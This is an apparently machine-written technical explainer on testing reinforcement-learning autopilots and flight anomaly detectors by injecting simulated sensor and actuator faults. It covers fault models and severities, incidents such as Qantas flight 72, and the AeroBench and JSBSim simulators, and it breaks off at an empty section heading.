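# Testing Learned Autopilots and Anomaly Detectors with Simulated Sensor and Actuator Faults

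## The flight control loop and the question a fault test asks

An autopilot is a controller that flies an aircraft without manual input from a pilot. Many times a second, it receives measurements of the aircraft's motion and sends commands to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. In a conventional autopilot, an engineer designs the rule that turns measurements into commands. In a learned autopilot, a training program finds that rule, usually by reinforcement learning, and the rule is typically a neural network. An anomaly detector is a separate program that monitors the flight data and raises an alarm when they no longer fit normal operation. Before engineers trust either program in an aircraft, they test it in a simulator by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. They make a sensor read wrong, or they hold a control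 surface still, and record what happens.

### Once round the loop

An autopilot might have to hold an aircraft's pitch angle, the angle between its nose and the horizon, constant. Its gyroscope measures the pitch rate, which is how fast that angle changes in degrees per second. The autopilot can move the elevator, the hinged rear part of the horizontal tail.

Suppose the nose starts to rise. The aircraft's true state *x* (its pitch angle, pitch rate, airspeed and so on) has changed. The gyroscope turns the true pitch rate into a measurement *y*, which is close to the truth but not equal to it. From *y* the autopilot computes a command *u*, say two degrees of elevator in the nose-down direction. An actuator, the electric or hydraulic motor attached to the surface, then drives the elevator to an actual deflection *δ*, which should match *u* after a short lag. The air pushes on the deflected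 elevator, the nose comes down, and the aircraft has a new state for the gyroscope to measure. With *t* counting time steps:

- sensor: *y*(*t*) = *h*(*x*(*t*)) + noise
- autopilot: *u*(*t*) = *π*(*y*(*t*))
- actuator: *δ*(*t*) = *a*(*u*(*t*))
- aircraft: *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *δ*(*t*), wind)

Real autopilots feed several measurements into *π*, and often a short history of them, but the order of events is the same.

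The autopilot has no direct access to *x* or *δ*. It works from *y* and *u*, and it performs well only while *y* stays close to the truth and *δ* stays close to *u*. A sensor fault makes *y* misrepresent *x*, and an actuator fault makes *δ* differ from *u*. Because the path is a loop, an error in one part spreads to the others. For example, if the gyroscope reads the pitch rate one degree per second too high, an autopilot holding that reading at zero will pitch the aircraft down at one degree per second.

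### Inner and outer loops

Holding pitch usually takes two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop compares the pitch angle with the target angle and commands a pitch rate to close the gap. The inner loop moves the elevator until the gyroscope measures that rate. This works only if the inner loop is much faster than the outer one. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports figures for a conventional autopilot of this kind in a nonlinear simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft. The pitch-rate loop reached 90 percent of the commanded rate in 0.06 seconds, overshot by 26 percent and settled in about 0.44 seconds. The outer loops ran three to five times slower than the inner loops they commanded.

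A learned autopilot can take over either loop, and the choice determines which faults reach it first. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned outer loop flies a real palm-sized quadrotor by sending desired rotation rates to a conventional onboard controller, which tracks them. A gyroscope fault in this design directly affects the conventional controller.

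Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe trials of a learned controller in the inner loop of a Cessna Citation II, a business jet. The controller tracked pitch rate with the elevator and, in separate trials, roll rate with the ailerons and rudder. The team marked five of the 21 trials, flown in 2022 and 2023, as not meeting the design specification. In two of these, both pitch trials, the controller's learned parameters for the aircraft's response were inverted. All five were among the ten trials in which the controller learned first and then flew with fixed parameters. The other eleven, in which it learned continuously, all met the specification. A companion paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller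 and colleagues, 2024), calls these flights the world's first demonstration of such a system in this class of aircraft.

The Citation controller learned from scratch in flight at the start of each trial, but controllers more often learn beforehand in a simulator. At each time step, the network receives the simulated aircraft's state and outputs a command, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the result. Over thousands of simulated flights, the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) reviews these algorithms.

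A learned controller's behavior depends heavily on the reward used to train it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), 6,000 training flights produced a controller that stopped a simulated aircraft's unwanted rotation but made the control surfaces chatter, because the reward did not penalize rapid changes of command. The controller's behavior also depends on which faults occur during training. If the elevator never stuck in training, then training did not shape the network's response to a stuck elevator.

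### Why the design gives no margin

Engineers can assess much of a conventional autopilot's robustness before it flies. A feedback loop becomes unstable when its corrections are too strong or come too late, so that each one overshoots by more than the last. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes the classical safety margins against this. The gain margin is the factor by which the real aircraft's response can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Typical requirements are a gain margin of 6 decibels in either direction, which is a factor of two, and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

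Both numbers come from the loop response *L*, which is the aircraft model multiplied by the controller. A change of gain *g* brings the loop to the edge of instability when 1 + *gL* = 0 at some frequency. In an example from Seiler and colleagues with a fixed controller gain of 25, the loop stays stable until the gain rises by a factor of 3.6, and it tolerates 29.1 degrees of extra lag at 1.78 radians per second, which is a delay of roughly 0.29 seconds. An engineer can therefore tell from the equations alone that this loop stays stable when an actuator delivers half the commanded effect, but not when a sensor lags by half a second.

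The calculation needs a linear loop, one in which doubling the measurement always doubles the command. A neural network is not linear. An extra degree per second in the gyroscope reading may change the command a lot near level flight and hardly at all when the elevator is close to the end of its travel. An engineer can approximate the network with a straight line at one flight condition and compute a margin there, but the margin holds only near that condition. According to *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026), a nonlinear system can pass every check on its linearised version and still be unstable at some flight condition. The paper's remedy is extensive Monte Carlo simulation, meaning many simulated flights under randomly drawn conditions, before any flight test.

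Experiments can also determine a learned autopilot's stability margins. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, trained a network to set the gains of a conventional autopilot for a simulated tail-controlled airframe, then investigated the autopilot's gain and phase margins numerically. It met the usual criteria in the conditions they simulated, but this doesn't establish that the design would meet them in other conditions.

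Neural networks can sometimes come with a guarantee. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) point out that US aviation regulations include gain and phase margins, and that networks trained in the standard way give no guarantees about the control loop they are part of. They alternate ordinary training steps with a correction step that moves the network back into the set of controllers with a provable margin. The proof covers linear systems with bounded uncertainties, and they demonstrate the method on a simulated flexible rod on a cart.

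*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) instead builds the network around a classical controller that is already stable. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), the designer trains the network, tries to compute a certificate, and retrains if none is found. A finished network can also be checked by formal proof, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the computation needed by Reluplex, the first solver built for this purpose, grows exponentially with the size of the network. So a network trained on reward alone comes with no guarantee, and a team that plans for one from the start may get one that rests on assumptions an aircraft only partly meets.

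Even a proven stability margin would not be enough, because a loop can fail in ways other than changes in gain and lag. A jammed elevator breaks the loop, so *δ* no longer depends on *u*, and a stability margin doesn't cover that. A constant gyroscope error in a linear loop shifts the point at which the aircraft settles but doesn't affect stability. With a network in the loop, the error also moves the network's inputs to a region where its response may be steeper and the original margin no longer applies. This is why learned autopilots are tested with faults.

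### Noise, faults, wind and anomalies

Four things can make the flight data look odd, or look odd without anything being broken, and a test has to keep them apart.

Noise is random error that varies from sample to sample. A healthy gyroscope on a motionless aircraft gives readings that scatter around zero, and the scatter largely averages out.

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), in *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of the system from its usual or acceptable condition. For sensors and actuators, that means a lasting departure from specified behaviour. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, give the examples of a gyroscope with a constant bias, a rudder that sticks, and an engine that delivers only part of its power. They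 class damage to the aircraft itself, such as a broken wing, separately. IFAC reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of a required function, so an elevator that jams permanently is both a fault and a failure.

A disturbance comes from outside. When a gust lifts the nose, *x* changes, but every component still works. The gyroscope measures the change correctly, and the elevator goes where the autopilot sends it.

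An anomaly is a stretch of measurements and commands that does not fit the pattern of normal flight, whatever the cause. A violent gust can produce an anomaly when there is no fault, while a small gyroscope bias is a fault that may produce no visible anomaly. Because the detector uses only this data, an alarm is evidence of a fault, but sometimes rather weak evidence.

### Two questions

A fault test checks whether the autopilot keeps the aircraft safe after the fault begins, and whether the detector raises an alarm early enough for a pilot or a backup controller to do something useful. These need separate verdicts because they concern different programs and different remedies. Razzaghi and colleagues describe the same split in control design. Passive fault-tolerant control is robust enough to tolerate a fault that nobody has detected. Active fault-tolerant control has to detect the fault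 before changing its strategy, so a late alarm can make it fail. Keipour and colleagues argue that fast, reliable detection can make the difference between a crash and a safe emergency landing.

The pitch-holding autopilot shows how the answers can differ. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the aircraft counts as safe while its pitch angle stays within 10 degrees of the target. The detector predicts each gyroscope reading from earlier readings and commands, and it raises an alarm when the prediction is off by more than 0.5 degrees per second.

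| | Alarm in time | No alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft stays safe** | The elevator moves half as far as commanded. The autopilot commands more and holds pitch. The weak response trips the alarm at the next large correction. | The gyroscope reads 0.2 degrees per second too high. A separate sensor supplies the pitch angle. |
| **Aircraft does not stay safe** | The elevator jams nose-down. The alarm comes within half a second, but no elevator command can help. A pilot has a few seconds to use another control. | The gyroscope reads 0.2 degrees per second too high. The autopilot works out the pitch angle by adding up the same gyroscope's readings. |

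The fault is the same throughout the right-hand column: a gyroscope bias of 0.2 degrees per second. With a separate pitch-angle sensor, the outer loop corrects for the bias. If it commands one degree per second of pitch rate for every degree of pitch error, the aircraft settles 0.2 degrees below its target, which hardly matters. Without that sensor, the autopilot holds the gyroscope reading at zero while the nose sinks at 0.2 degrees per second. Its computed pitch angle stays on target, even as the true angle passes the 10-degree limit after 50 seconds. During that time, the bias never pushes a reading far enough from its prediction to trip the alarm.

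## How sensor and actuator faults are modelled

Engineers model a fault by changing one term in the simulator's equation for the sensor or actuator. The fault's severity is the size of that change, for example a bias of 0.5 degrees per second or a delay of 90 milliseconds. The usual catalogue has fewer than twenty faults. Most take only a line or two of code, but choosing severities that resemble what happens in real aircraft is harder.

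### Sensor faults

In the table below, *s*(*t*) is the true value of a quantity at time step *t*, *y*(*t*) is the sensor's reading and *t*₀ is the time step when the fault starts. The last column shows what a gyroscope would read while the aircraft pitches up at a steady 4 degrees per second.

| Fault | Formula | Typical physical cause | Reading at a true 4°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *w*(*t*), with each *w*(*t*) an independent draw from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* | Electrical noise, fine vibration | 3.97, 4.05, 4.01 |
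| Constant bias | *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *b* | Poor calibration, a sensor mounted askew | 4.5, if *b* is 0.5 |
| Scale-factor error | *y*(*t*) = (1 + *k*)·*s*(*t*) | Wrong calibration slope, often from temperature | 4.4, if *k* is 0.1 |
| Drift | *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *r*·(*t* − *t*₀) | A sensor that warms up or ages | 4.6 after a minute, if the error grows by 0.01 each second |
| Spike | *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *A* at isolated steps | Corrupted data | 4, 4, 54, 4, if *A* is 50 |
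| Frozen value | *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t*₀) for all later steps | An iced vane, a program that has hung | 4, even after the aircraft stops pitching |
| Dropout | No new *y*(*t*) for some steps | A loose connector, a lost message | 4, nothing, nothing, 4 |
| Quantisation | *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) rounded to the nearest multiple of *q* | Conversion to a digital number | 4.0 if *q* is 0.5, and still 4.0 at a true 4.2 |
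| Delay | *y*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − *d*) | Processing and transmission | 4, for a moment after the true rate has changed |

Noise, quantisation and delay are present in every healthy digital sensor. They become faults when they exceed what the sensor's specification allows.

Some faults look alike until the aircraft's motion changes. While the aircraft pitches steadily at 4 degrees per second, a bias of 0.4 degrees per second and a scale-factor error of 10 percent have the same effect on the measured pitch rate. When the rotation stops, only the bias still affects the reading. The formula for a frozen value has no severity parameter. The error is the difference between the value at onset and the current value, so a sensor that freezes in steady cruise stays almost exactly right until the flight condition changes. A simulated flight hardly tests this fault if the aircraft never manoeuvres after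 onset.

All nine fit into one measurement model with two steps:

- *m*(*t*) = round( clip( (1 + *k*)·*s*(*t*) + *b* + *r*·(*t* − *t*₀) + *w*(*t*) + *p*(*t*) ) )
- *y*(*t*) = *g*(*t*)·*m*(*t* − *d*) + (1 − *g*(*t*))·*y*(*t* − 1)

The first line produces a measurement. The term *p*(*t*) is zero except at spikes, clipping keeps the result within the sensor's range, and rounding quantises it. The second line delivers the measurement *d* steps later through a gate *g*(*t*), which is 1 when a new value arrives and 0 when the old one stays in place. A gate that closes for a few steps gives a dropout, and one that closes for good gives a frozen value. If it opens only at every fifth step, the result is a slow sensor. (Some systems put a zero in place of a missing sample. That is a much harsher fault, since the autopilot may take the zero for a real reading.)

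The order matters. If the simulator adds noise after the gate, a frozen sensor goes on jittering and no longer resembles a frozen sensor.

*FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft flying close to the ground. Its sensors report attitude, rotation rates, and position and velocity from satellite navigation. The user can degrade each channel separately with Gaussian noise, constant bias, scale-factor error, clipping, quantisation, a reduced sampling rate and delay, though attitude has fewer options. To model delay, the simulator timestamps each measurement and releases it only after the chosen time has passed. It stores attitude as four numbers whose squares must add up to one, so an error added carelessly would describe an orientation that can't exist. The attitude channel therefore allows only noise and limits, and the simulator rescales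 the four numbers afterwards.

The FALCON-S list does not include drift, spikes or frozen values, so a user would have to add them. The sensor model is also off by default, so a learned controller receives the true state unless someone switches the sensors on. A controller trained in a simulator with a configurable sensor model may therefore never have encountered a sensor error.

### Noise that outlasts a single sample

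In white noise, the error in one sample gives no information about the error in the next, but real errors often persist. For one flight-test campaign, Delft University of Technology's research aircraft, a Cessna Citation II called the PH-LAB, carried vanes on a boom to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wing. The boom flexed in flight and added a 10-hertz wobble to the vanes' readings, which the engineers modelled as a sine wave.

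For errors that wander irregularly, the standard formula is

*w*(*t*) = *φ*·*w*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

where *e*(*t*) is fresh white noise and *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous error that carries over. With *φ* = 0 this is white noise again. With *φ* = 0.95, each error keeps 95 percent of the one before, and the correlation between two errors takes about 14 samples to fall by half. Simulators already treat wind like this. In FALCON-S, turbulence starts as white noise and passes through filters, so that gusts build up and die away over many time steps.

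The standard deviation of *w* is that of *e* divided by √(1 − *φ*²), so raising *φ* makes the noise larger as well as slower to change. At *φ* = 0.95, the standard deviation of *w* is 3.2 times that of *e*. An experimenter who raises *φ* without rescaling *e* can't tell which of the two changes made the autopilot perform worse. Multiplying *e* by √(1 − *φ*²), about 0.31 at *φ* = 0.95, keeps the standard deviation of *w* the same.

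The difference shows up when a controller smooths its inputs. Suppose it averages the last 100 gyroscope readings. If the noise is white, the errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 1/√100, or a tenth, of a single reading's. Correlated errors cancel much less. For a long average, *N* correlated samples are worth about

*N*·(1 − *φ*)/(1 + *φ*)

independent ones. With *N* = 100 and *φ* = 0.95 that comes to 100 × 0.05/1.95, or about 2.6, and the standard deviation falls only to about 0.6 of its original value. The shortcut is slightly pessimistic for a window this short. Summing all the correlations exactly gives 3.2 independent samples and a standard deviation of 0.56. Either way, an engineer who expected a 90 percent reduction gets about 40 percent.

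Smoothing also delays the signal, by the same amount for both kinds of noise. At 100 samples per second, an average over the last 100 readings lags the true value by about half a second, which is more than the example loop from Seiler and colleagues can tolerate. Cutting the correlated noise to a tenth would take roughly 3,900 samples, or 39 seconds of data, which is too long for any autopilot to wait for a pitch-rate estimate. A filter tuned against white noise in a simulator can therefore look far more useful than it will be in flight.

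A constant bias is the extreme case because the error never changes, so averaging cannot reduce it. *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023) tested three learned controllers that steer a drone around obstacles, and added two standard filters: a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, and a Kalman filter, which weighs each measurement against a prediction. With filtering, one of the three controllers succeeded in close to 70 percent of runs across the whole range of random noise, but the filters helped none of them against a pure bias. The task was obstacle avoidance rather than attitude control, but averaging works the same way in both.

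### Actuator faults

In the first section's notation, the autopilot commands a deflection *u* and the surface reaches an actual deflection *δ*. A simulated actuator can close the gap between them like this:

- *c*(*t*) = *λ*·*u*(*t* − *d*) + *n*(*t*) + *A*·sin(2π*ft*)
- *δ*(*t* + 1) = limit( *δ*(*t*) + rate( *α*·(*c*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*)) ) )

The first line gives the command that takes effect. In a healthy actuator, *λ* is 1, and the noise *n* and the oscillation *A* are zero. In the second line, the surface covers a fraction *α* of the remaining distance at each step, "rate" caps how far the surface can move in one step, and "limit" keeps it within its mechanical travel.

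| Fault | Change to the model | Typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Excess lag | Smaller *α* | Weak motor, stiff bearing |
| Lower rate limit | Smaller cap on each step | Low hydraulic pressure, heavy air load |
| Earlier saturation | Narrower travel | Obstruction, damaged linkage |
| Added noise | *n*(*t*) is not zero | Electrical interference, worn position feedback |
| Loss of effectiveness | *δ* = *λ*·*u* once the surface settles, with *λ* below 1 | Partial loss of actuator power, damaged surface |
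| Jam | *δ*(*t*) = *δ*(*t*₀) | Seized mechanism |
| Hard-over | *δ* runs to one end of its travel and stays there | Failed control electronics or valve |
| Oscillation | *A* is not zero | Fault in the actuator's own feedback loop |

A healthy actuator also has lag, a rate limit and saturation. On the PH-LAB, engineers fitted a model to recorded flight data and found a pure delay of about 40 milliseconds, a lag with a time constant of about 80 milliseconds and a maximum rate of 19.7 degrees per second. The elevator could travel from −17 to 15 degrees.

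With these numbers, the actuator's response depends on the size of the command. A one-degree elevator command never reaches the rate limit, and the surface completes 90 percent of the movement in about 0.23 seconds. A five-degree command reaches the limit immediately and takes about 0.31 seconds. Linear margin calculations omit this effect. It is worse with a weak actuator, because the surface then takes longest to complete the autopilot's largest corrections.

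The actuator's lag protects the aircraft from some noise. If a command at 100 steps per second carries small white noise, an actuator with the PH-LAB's time constant passes only about a quarter of it to the surface, compared with about 84 percent of correlated noise of the same size with *φ* = 0.95. The lag also makes white noise correlated, since the surface can't jump between samples.

FALCON-S models the healthy actuator in slightly more detail. Its servo model is second-order, so the surface has momentum and can slightly overshoot the commanded position before it settles. The elevator stops at 20 degrees in either direction.

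Loss of effectiveness is the mildest fault in the lower half of the table. The surface still responds to commands, but more weakly, and in a linear loop the gain margin accommodates the reduction. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) simulated a 70 percent loss of aileron effectiveness (*λ* = 0.3) on a Cessna Citation 500. They also jammed the rudder at −15 degrees and, in a separate test, limited the elevator to ±2.5 degrees instead of its normal range of roughly −20 to 15 degrees.

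The factor *λ* can represent either an actuator that moves the surface less than it should, or a surface that moves fully but produces less aerodynamic force because part of it is missing. Dally and van Kampen modelled the partial loss of the horizontal tail in the second way, by reducing the elevator's aerodynamic effect by 70 percent. The aircraft may respond similarly to both faults, but a sensor on the surface would reveal the first and read normally in the second. This difference matters greatly for an anomaly detector that uses that sensor.

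Jams and hard-overs are both modelled as a control surface stuck in one position, and the position determines how severe the fault is. An elevator that jams near its normal cruise position may leave an aircraft flying level, with little ability to manoeuvre. One that runs to the end of its travel pitches the aircraft hard immediately. Describing the fault only as "a jammed elevator" in a test report therefore leaves out its severity. Modelling an oscillation requires both an amplitude and a frequency. Frequency matters because the aircraft's inertia smooths out fast oscillations, while slow ones move the whole aircraft.

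### How large to make a fault

Engineers get fault severities from measurements on a real aircraft, from specifications, or from their own judgment. The values below are an example of measurement. They come from an analysis of the PH-LAB aircraft's flight data and from earlier work on the same aircraft, with variances converted to standard deviations and radians to degrees.

| Measurement | Noise (standard deviation) | Bias | Resolution | Delay | Samples per second |
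|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, pitch and yaw rate | 0.036°/s | 0.0017°/s | 0.00004°/s | 90 ms | 52 |
| Roll and pitch angle | 0.0018° | 0.23° | 0.00006° | 90 ms | 52 |
| Acceleration | 0.0039 g | 0.0025 g | 0.00012 g | 117 ms | 52 |
| Airspeed | 0.029 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 0.032 m/s | 300 ms | 16 or 8 |
| Altitude | 0.067 m | 0.008 m | 0.30 m | 300 ms | 16 |
| Angle of attack and sideslip (boom) | 0.016° | 0.10° | 0.0055° | 100 ms | 100 |
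| Control-surface position | 0.042° | 0.14° | not given | about 0 | 100 |

Noise is often the smallest source of error in this table. The bias in pitch angle is more than 100 times the noise, and the bias in airspeed is more than 80 times the noise. For altitude, the 0.30-metre resolution matters at least as much as the noise. A test that uses only the noise column therefore leaves out most of the error, even though the noise values come from real measurements.

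The gyroscopes appear to be an exception, because their bias is only a twentieth of the noise. But if the autopilot has no separate pitch-angle sensor, as in the earlier example, the bias accumulates into an error of about 1 degree after ten minutes, while white noise of the measured size typically produces an error of about 0.12 degrees. How much an error matters depends on what the autopilot does with the measurement, so the table alone is not enough to rank the faults.

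Delays also differ between channels. On the PH-LAB, the measurement of a control surface's position arrives almost at once, and the measurement of the resulting rotation arrives 90 milliseconds later. A controller that relates the two therefore compares measurements from different times unless the signals are synchronised. *Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Flight Control* describes a controller of this kind for the PH-LAB, which is conventional rather than learned. In simulation, delay or noise in the rotation rates significantly degraded its performance, as did delay or bias in the actuator measurements. Part of the remedy was an algorithm that estimates the delay during flight and synchronises the signals.

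Measured values describe only a working aircraft. Dally and van Kampen tested their learned autopilot with the PH-LAB's noise and bias, which shows how it copes with ordinary sensors. The table doesn't include the size of a spike or the rate of an abnormal drift, because a healthy aircraft has neither.

Specifications can fill part of the gap. A manufacturer's data sheet gives the largest bias or delay a sensor should have, and a tester can start there and go beyond it. For turbulence, FALCON-S follows a US military specification in which the wind speed at 20 feet sets the strength of the gusts, with 15 knots for light turbulence, 30 for moderate and 45 for severe. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 30 knots as its moderate level in a simulation of the CZ-150 aircraft, so readers can compare the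 wind in the two simulators.

The sensor errors in the same papers are much harder to compare. The CZ-150 simulation adds noise of 0.01 radians per second to the rotation rates, about 16 times the PH-LAB's value, and 2 metres per second to the airspeed, about 70 times. The PH-LAB is a business jet, and cheaper sensors on the CZ-150 could justify both differences. El Hariry and colleagues test robustness to sensor delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds and call 80 severe, but on the PH-LAB a delay of 90 milliseconds is normal for a rotation rate and 300 is normal for airspeed. Their test aircraft, a ground-effect prototype and a small radio-controlled plane, may well have faster sensors, but "severe" clearly means little unless the length of the delay and the aircraft are also given.

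When no measurement or specification exists, the tester has to choose the fault's severity, which is reasonable if they test many values, because the result of a single test depends on an arbitrary choice. The obstacle-avoidance experiments raised the bias from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01, and one controller's success rate reached zero at about 0.16. A sweep like this shows the severity at which the controller fails, and anyone who later measures the real bias can check how the controller performed at that value.

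### Faults seen in service

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched nose-down in cruise without any command from the pilots. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, the computers that supply airspeed, attitude and similar data, had begun to send out data with spikes. Many of the spikes probably arose when the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another. The unit sent the false angles of attack to the other computers as valid data.

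The first of these spikes read 50.6 degrees in ATSB's flight-recorder timeline, while an airliner's angle of attack in cruise is a few degrees. With noise like that of the PH-LAB's boom, an error this large would be roughly 3,000 standard deviations. Gaussian noise would therefore never produce it, unless the noise were so wide that every other reading became useless.

The timing of the spikes mattered as well as their size. The flight control computers compared three angle-of-attack values, and if one of the two they normally used departed from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but failed when a second came 1.2 seconds after the first, and the computers then commanded the elevators nose-down. The ATSB notes that peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations during the aircraft's development had all missed this weakness. A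 simulated spike fault therefore needs to specify the number of spikes and the time between them as well as their height, because injecting one spike per flight, however large, would not have revealed the problem.

Comparing three sensors can also fail if ice holds two of the three angle-of-attack vanes at the same angle, because the two stuck vanes agree and can outvote the healthy third. To simulate this, a tester has to apply the frozen-value formula to two sensors at once. Gaussian noise can't represent this fault because it scatters readings around the true angle, whereas a frozen vane's reading varies less than a healthy one's and departs from the true angle as the aircraft manoeuvres. Noise drawn independently for each sensor also wouldn't make two of them wrong in the same way.

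In a more recent case, on the actuator side of the control loop, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air on 30 October 2025 and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site, republishes the US National Transportation Safety Board's account. In a preliminary assessment, Airbus identified the software design of the elevator and aileron computers, which turn commands into movements of those surfaces, as a possible contributing factor. European and US regulators issued emergency directives in November 2025. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* quotes the worst case given in the European directive, "an uncommanded elevator movement."

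The cause of the JetBlue A320's pitch-down on 30 October 2025 is still in dispute. The preliminary notice in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, says that the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during a switchover between the computers. The airline's report to the US regulator, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, attributes the pitch-down to the second of these computers and adds that the autopilot stayed on. Airbus said at the time that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data these systems use. Passengers suing the airline and the manufacturer point to the switchover instead, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The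 board's investigation was still open when it published its account.

A simulation can reproduce what the aircraft did without identifying the cause. The closest entries in the catalogue are the jam and the hard-over, but both are permanent, and this fault went away. A better model adds a nose-down deflection to the elevator for 4 to 5 seconds and then removes it. White noise on the elevator command would not reproduce this fault, because at 100 steps per second, 5 seconds contain 500 independent errors, which push the nose up about as often as down. Correlated noise with *φ* very close to 1 could by chance push in one direction for that long, but the tester would not control when it did so or how hard it pushed.

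## How a fault is put into a simulated flight

A tester injects a fault by changing one or two lines of a simulator's code, and the rest of the code determines how the fault affects the aircraft. The test result is therefore only as reliable as the simulated aircraft. It also depends on where in the control loop the tester puts the fault, when the fault starts and how large it is.

### What the simulator computes

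A flight simulator holds the aircraft's state as a list of numbers and works out, many times a second, how each number is about to change. A rigid aircraft has six degrees of freedom, since it can move along three axes and rotate about three. That takes at least twelve numbers: three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, write out the full set of equations for a drone of 1.56 kilograms. The part that governs pitch looks like this:

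- *M* = ½*ρV*²·*S*·*c*·( *C*₀ + *C*₁·*α* + *C*₂·*qc*/(2*V*) + *C*₃·*δ* )
- *J*·d*q*/d*t* = *M* + terms from simultaneous roll and yaw

Here *M* is the turning effect of the air about the pitch axis, *ρ* the air density, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area, *c* the wing's average length from front to back, *α* the angle of attack, *q* the pitch rate, *δ* the elevator deflection and *J* the aircraft's resistance to being turned. The coefficient *C*₁ measures how strongly the aircraft turns back into the airflow, *C*₂ how strongly the air damps the rotation, and *C*₃ how strongly the elevator turns the aircraft. An actuator fault enters these equations directly, through *δ*, while a sensor fault affects the aircraft only through the autopilot's commands.

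The coefficients are constants for the small drone and tables of wind-tunnel data for a well-measured aircraft. The simulator interpolates between the table entries. An engine model adds the lag between throttle and thrust, and an actuator model turns each command into a deflection.

The simulator then moves the state forward by a fixed time step. The crudest method multiplies each rate of change by the step and adds the result to the state. Better methods combine several estimates of the rate of change. In both cases, the fixed step limits which faults a tester can inject. With a step of 20 milliseconds, a sensor can lag by 80 or 100 milliseconds, but the PH-LAB's 90-millisecond lag falls between two steps, so the tester has to interpolate or choose a shorter step.

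### AeroBench and JSBSim

Studies in this field often use one of two open simulators. One is AeroBench, a model of the F-16 fighter. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a test problem for verification software. The model has thirteen state variables for the aircraft (the usual twelve and the engine's lag) and three more for a conventional inner-loop controller. The user can compute the aerodynamics from interpolated wind-tunnel tables or from a polynomial fitted to them. The model assumes a flat Earth, and its designers tuned the controller at a single flight condition. At every step the code checks limits, for example that the aircraft is above the ground and that the pilot experiences between −2 and 9 g.

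AeroBench has no sensor or actuator models. Heidlauf and colleagues list them as a possible improvement, so a tester has to build both before injecting faults. The actuator model can follow the one in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), which gives its F-16 a first-order lag with limits on rate and travel, using values from a 1979 NASA report. For the sensors, the tester has to copy the state, corrupt only the copy, and have the controller read that copy. This is easy to get wrong in a simulator where the controller reads the state variables directly. Freezing the pitch rate in the state itself would simulate an aircraft that can't stop rotating rather than a frozen gyroscope.

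JSBSim is a general C++ program into which the user loads an aircraft. It comes with dozens of aircraft, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), whose own environment is built on the AeroBench equations. JSBSim also models turbulence, ground contact and the shape of the Earth, according to *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (Giral, Gomez and Le Clainche, 2024).

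If a JSBSim aircraft has its own flight control system, the tester has to decide which command to corrupt. In the experiments of Giral and colleagues, a learned controller commanded rotation rates and load factor, and the drone's built-in system converted these commands into surface deflections. A tester should simulate a jammed elevator by fixing its deflection after that conversion. If the tester freezes the learned controller's output instead, the built-in system will keep moving the supposedly jammed elevator to stabilise the aircraft.

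### What "high-fidelity" promises

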